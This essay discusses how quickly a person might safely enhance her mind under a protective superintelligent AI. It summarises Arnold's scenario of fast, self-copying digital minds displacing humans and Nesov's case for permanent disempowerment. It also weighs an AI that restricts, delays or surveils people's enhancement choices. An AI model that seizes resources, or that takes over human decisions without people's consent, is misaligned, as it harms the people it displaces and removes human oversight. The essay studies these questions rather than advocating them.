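Suppose she has 1,400 years left, and an enhanced year is worth two ordinary ones. If the jump goes well, it gives her the equivalent of 2,800 ordinary years. If she instead changes gradually over 36 years, and those years are worth no more than ordinary ones, she gets 36 + 2 × 1,364 = 2,764, or 1.3% less. The slow plan is therefore worth choosing if the jump has a 2% chance of destroying everything she cares about and the slow plan has almost none. If an enhanced year were worth a hundred ordinary ones, the slow plan would still give her only about 2.5% less.

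The answer is very different if the AI can't cure ageing. With 40 years left, Ruth would get 80 from the jump and 44 from the slow plan, a loss of 45%. The slow plan would be worth that loss only if the jump were very dangerous. So such an AI should make exceptions for people who are running out of time.

Bostrom also finds that the best delay is short both when safety improves very quickly and when it hardly improves at all. Waiting isn't worth much if people learn nothing from it. The same should apply to the gaps between Ruth's steps, so an AI should be able to justify a fifth year of waiting by saying what it expects to learn that it hadn't learned in the fourth.

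### Rivals who do not wait

So far Ruth has been free to take her time, but she may not be if other people enhance themselves faster. Suppose she and a rival start out equally capable. If she improves by 10% a year and he doubles his ability every year, he will be about 400 times as capable as she is after a decade. If he wants her job, or her country's territory, she will probably have to speed up or lose it.

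Raymond Arnold, who works on the LessWrong forum, thinks this could happen even if AI arrives fairly gently. *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* assumes that the first AIs are moderately kind, that defences against dangerous ones work well, and that the Earth has special protection, but also that nobody has fully solved alignment and no single authority is in charge. Digital minds can copy themselves, and some will eventually try to take as many resources as they can. These will have more descendants than the others, who will be greedy too. Because digital minds think so fast, a single year may contain centuries of such competition.

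He guesses, without much confidence, that within 10 to 80 years most biological humans would be dead or dying out, or would have had to give up their humanity much faster than they wanted. Part of his intuition comes from *Factorio*, a game about building factories on a planet that already has inhabitants. He tried hard to leave them alone, but the only oil he could find at first was under one of their colonies. He eventually found another oil field, but it took a long time. Digital minds in a hurry might be less patient with people who seem to them to move about as slowly as plants.

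The best reply is that a protective AI exists to prevent this. Arnold's scenario assumes there isn't one, and he argues that some powerful, permanent safeguard is needed. If such an AI protects slow people from fast ones, Ruth can take 36 years without losing her home. But a speed limit without that protection is worse than none, because it would hold back the people who obeyed it and leave them vulnerable to those who didn't. If even one person in a million refused, that would be about 8,000 people.

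People who enhance themselves slowly could also survive but lose their chance to catch up. Vladimir Nesov's *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that AIs may care about humanity just enough to keep it comfortable on a tiny share of the universe's resources. People could live very well, but they would not have enough matter for any individual to grow to the level of the strongest AIs. Nesov's concern is that this limit would be permanent. He doesn't think that living under a superintelligence has to mean coercion, since people already live under the laws of physics and still make their own decisions.

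He puts the number of reachable galaxies at about four billion, or roughly half a galaxy for each person now alive. Even if humanity got only as much matter as the sun contains, each person's share would allow a brain to grow tenfold about 20 times. At one tenfold increase every 350 years, that would take about 7,000 years, so Ruth would not notice the limit for a long time. But a protective AI that asked people to go slowly could reasonably set aside a share for them to grow into later, so that those who went fast did not take everything first.

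Nesov also thinks people greatly overestimate the need to hurry. He argues against building AI soon and says humanity could wait a thousand years, because nearly all the dangers in that time would come from people themselves. A world organised enough to enforce the wait could probably deal with those dangers too. If he is right, a few decades between one enhanced mind and the next should hardly matter, at least to people who can expect to live through them.

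### Mistakes that last

A protective AI strong enough to hold everyone back might do so forever. Arnold recalls that when people tell Robin Hanson they find some vision of the distant future dreadful, he tends to ask whether they are against anything ever changing. Ruling out such futures would require controlling what every being in the universe could do, which could easily prevent a great deal of good as well. Arnold agrees and says this is why the problem is hard. The AI would need the judgement to permit strange things that nobody has thought of yet.

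Philosophers have had a similar argument about whole civilisations. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord proposes that humanity first make itself safe from catastrophe and then spend a long time working out what kind of future would be best. He suggests centuries or more for this "Long Reflection", and others have suggested up to a million years. Robin Hanson opposes the idea in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021). In the discussion *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, one commenter attributed the disagreement to values, since Hanson has little interest in steering the far future by present standards. Hanson replied that he does have values, and that the future he has described, full of minds copied from human brains, probably contains more of what he values than the present world does.

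A speed limit is much less likely than a million years of reflection to freeze development. Under a limit of 10% a year, a person's capacity could still grow nearly 14,000-fold in a century. The greater danger is that the AI sets the limit when it has the least information and never revises it. As a simple precaution, each rule could expire after, say, twenty years unless people chose to renew it.

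Sandberg argues that a central power's mistakes affect everyone, whereas an individual's mistakes mostly affect only that individual. If a thousand people each choose their own pace and have a 10% chance of choosing disastrously, about a hundred will meet disaster and the rest can learn from them. If one authority chooses for all thousand with the same chance of error, the expected number of disasters is still a hundred, but there is a 10% chance that all thousand meet disaster together. A superintelligence would presumably make far fewer mistakes, but each would still affect everyone. Different communities could instead try different limits, as long as people were free to move between them.

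Another objection is that preventing drift might require a regime worse than the drift. Values have changed in every generation, and an authority would have to control culture, upbringing and biology everywhere and forever to stop this completely. Few people would accept that to preserve the values of the 2020s. But a protective AI could leave ordinary change alone and slow only enhancements that might change someone's values faster than she could follow.

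How much surveillance this takes depends on which of Yudkowsky's three cases applies. The AI can withhold its own help without watching anyone, but it has to watch markets to control sales, and it would have to watch bedrooms and garages to stop people using devices they have built at home. At first, when only the AI can perform enhancements, refusing will be enough. As people become more capable, more of them will be able to enhance themselves without its help, and the AI will have to choose between a limit that some people evade and one that requires intrusive surveillance. Some evasion may be acceptable for changes that harm only the person who makes them, but it would be much harder to accept for a change that could make someone dangerous to everybody else.

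### Who decides

In the comments on *Harmful Options*, Hanson asked whom people should trust to take away their choices. Yudkowsky answered that adults are very rarely justified in doing this to other adults who haven't chosen to trust them, but that parents do it to children because they know far more and care about them. He thinks that people distrust authority partly because human rulers are foolish and have bad incentives, and that a truly benevolent superintelligence would deserve more trust. A protective AI is benevolent by definition, but Ruth has to decide whether the AI in front of her is protective, and a malevolent AI would also claim to be.

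Some of this argument is already public. In November 2026, Mills's Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (2026) reported that some employees of the AI company Anthropic thought humanity should in many cases hand authority to superintelligent systems, while Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI argued for keeping people in charge. According to Castro's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it absurd to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will, and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task. Axios stood by its story.

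By that distinction, operating on Ruth's brain is a task, but deciding how fast everyone's mind may change is government. People could do the governing by voting on the limits, and the AI could estimate the risks and carry out the changes. This would be more legitimate than leaving everything to the AI, though it might not work for long. At first, an unenhanced majority would vote on what a few enhanced people could do to themselves. A century later, the enhanced might be the majority, setting limits for people who couldn't follow the debate.

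It would help if the rules depended as little as possible on any view of which values are good. A test of maturity has to include somebody's idea of maturity, and the people who write it may fail anyone who disagrees with them. A maximum step size or a five-year wait treats a socialist and a landowner alike, though it does favour patient people over impatient ones. For anything more specific, the AI could use Ruth's own written commitments, so that she would decide which of her values it should protect, at least for as long as she could remember why she had chosen them.
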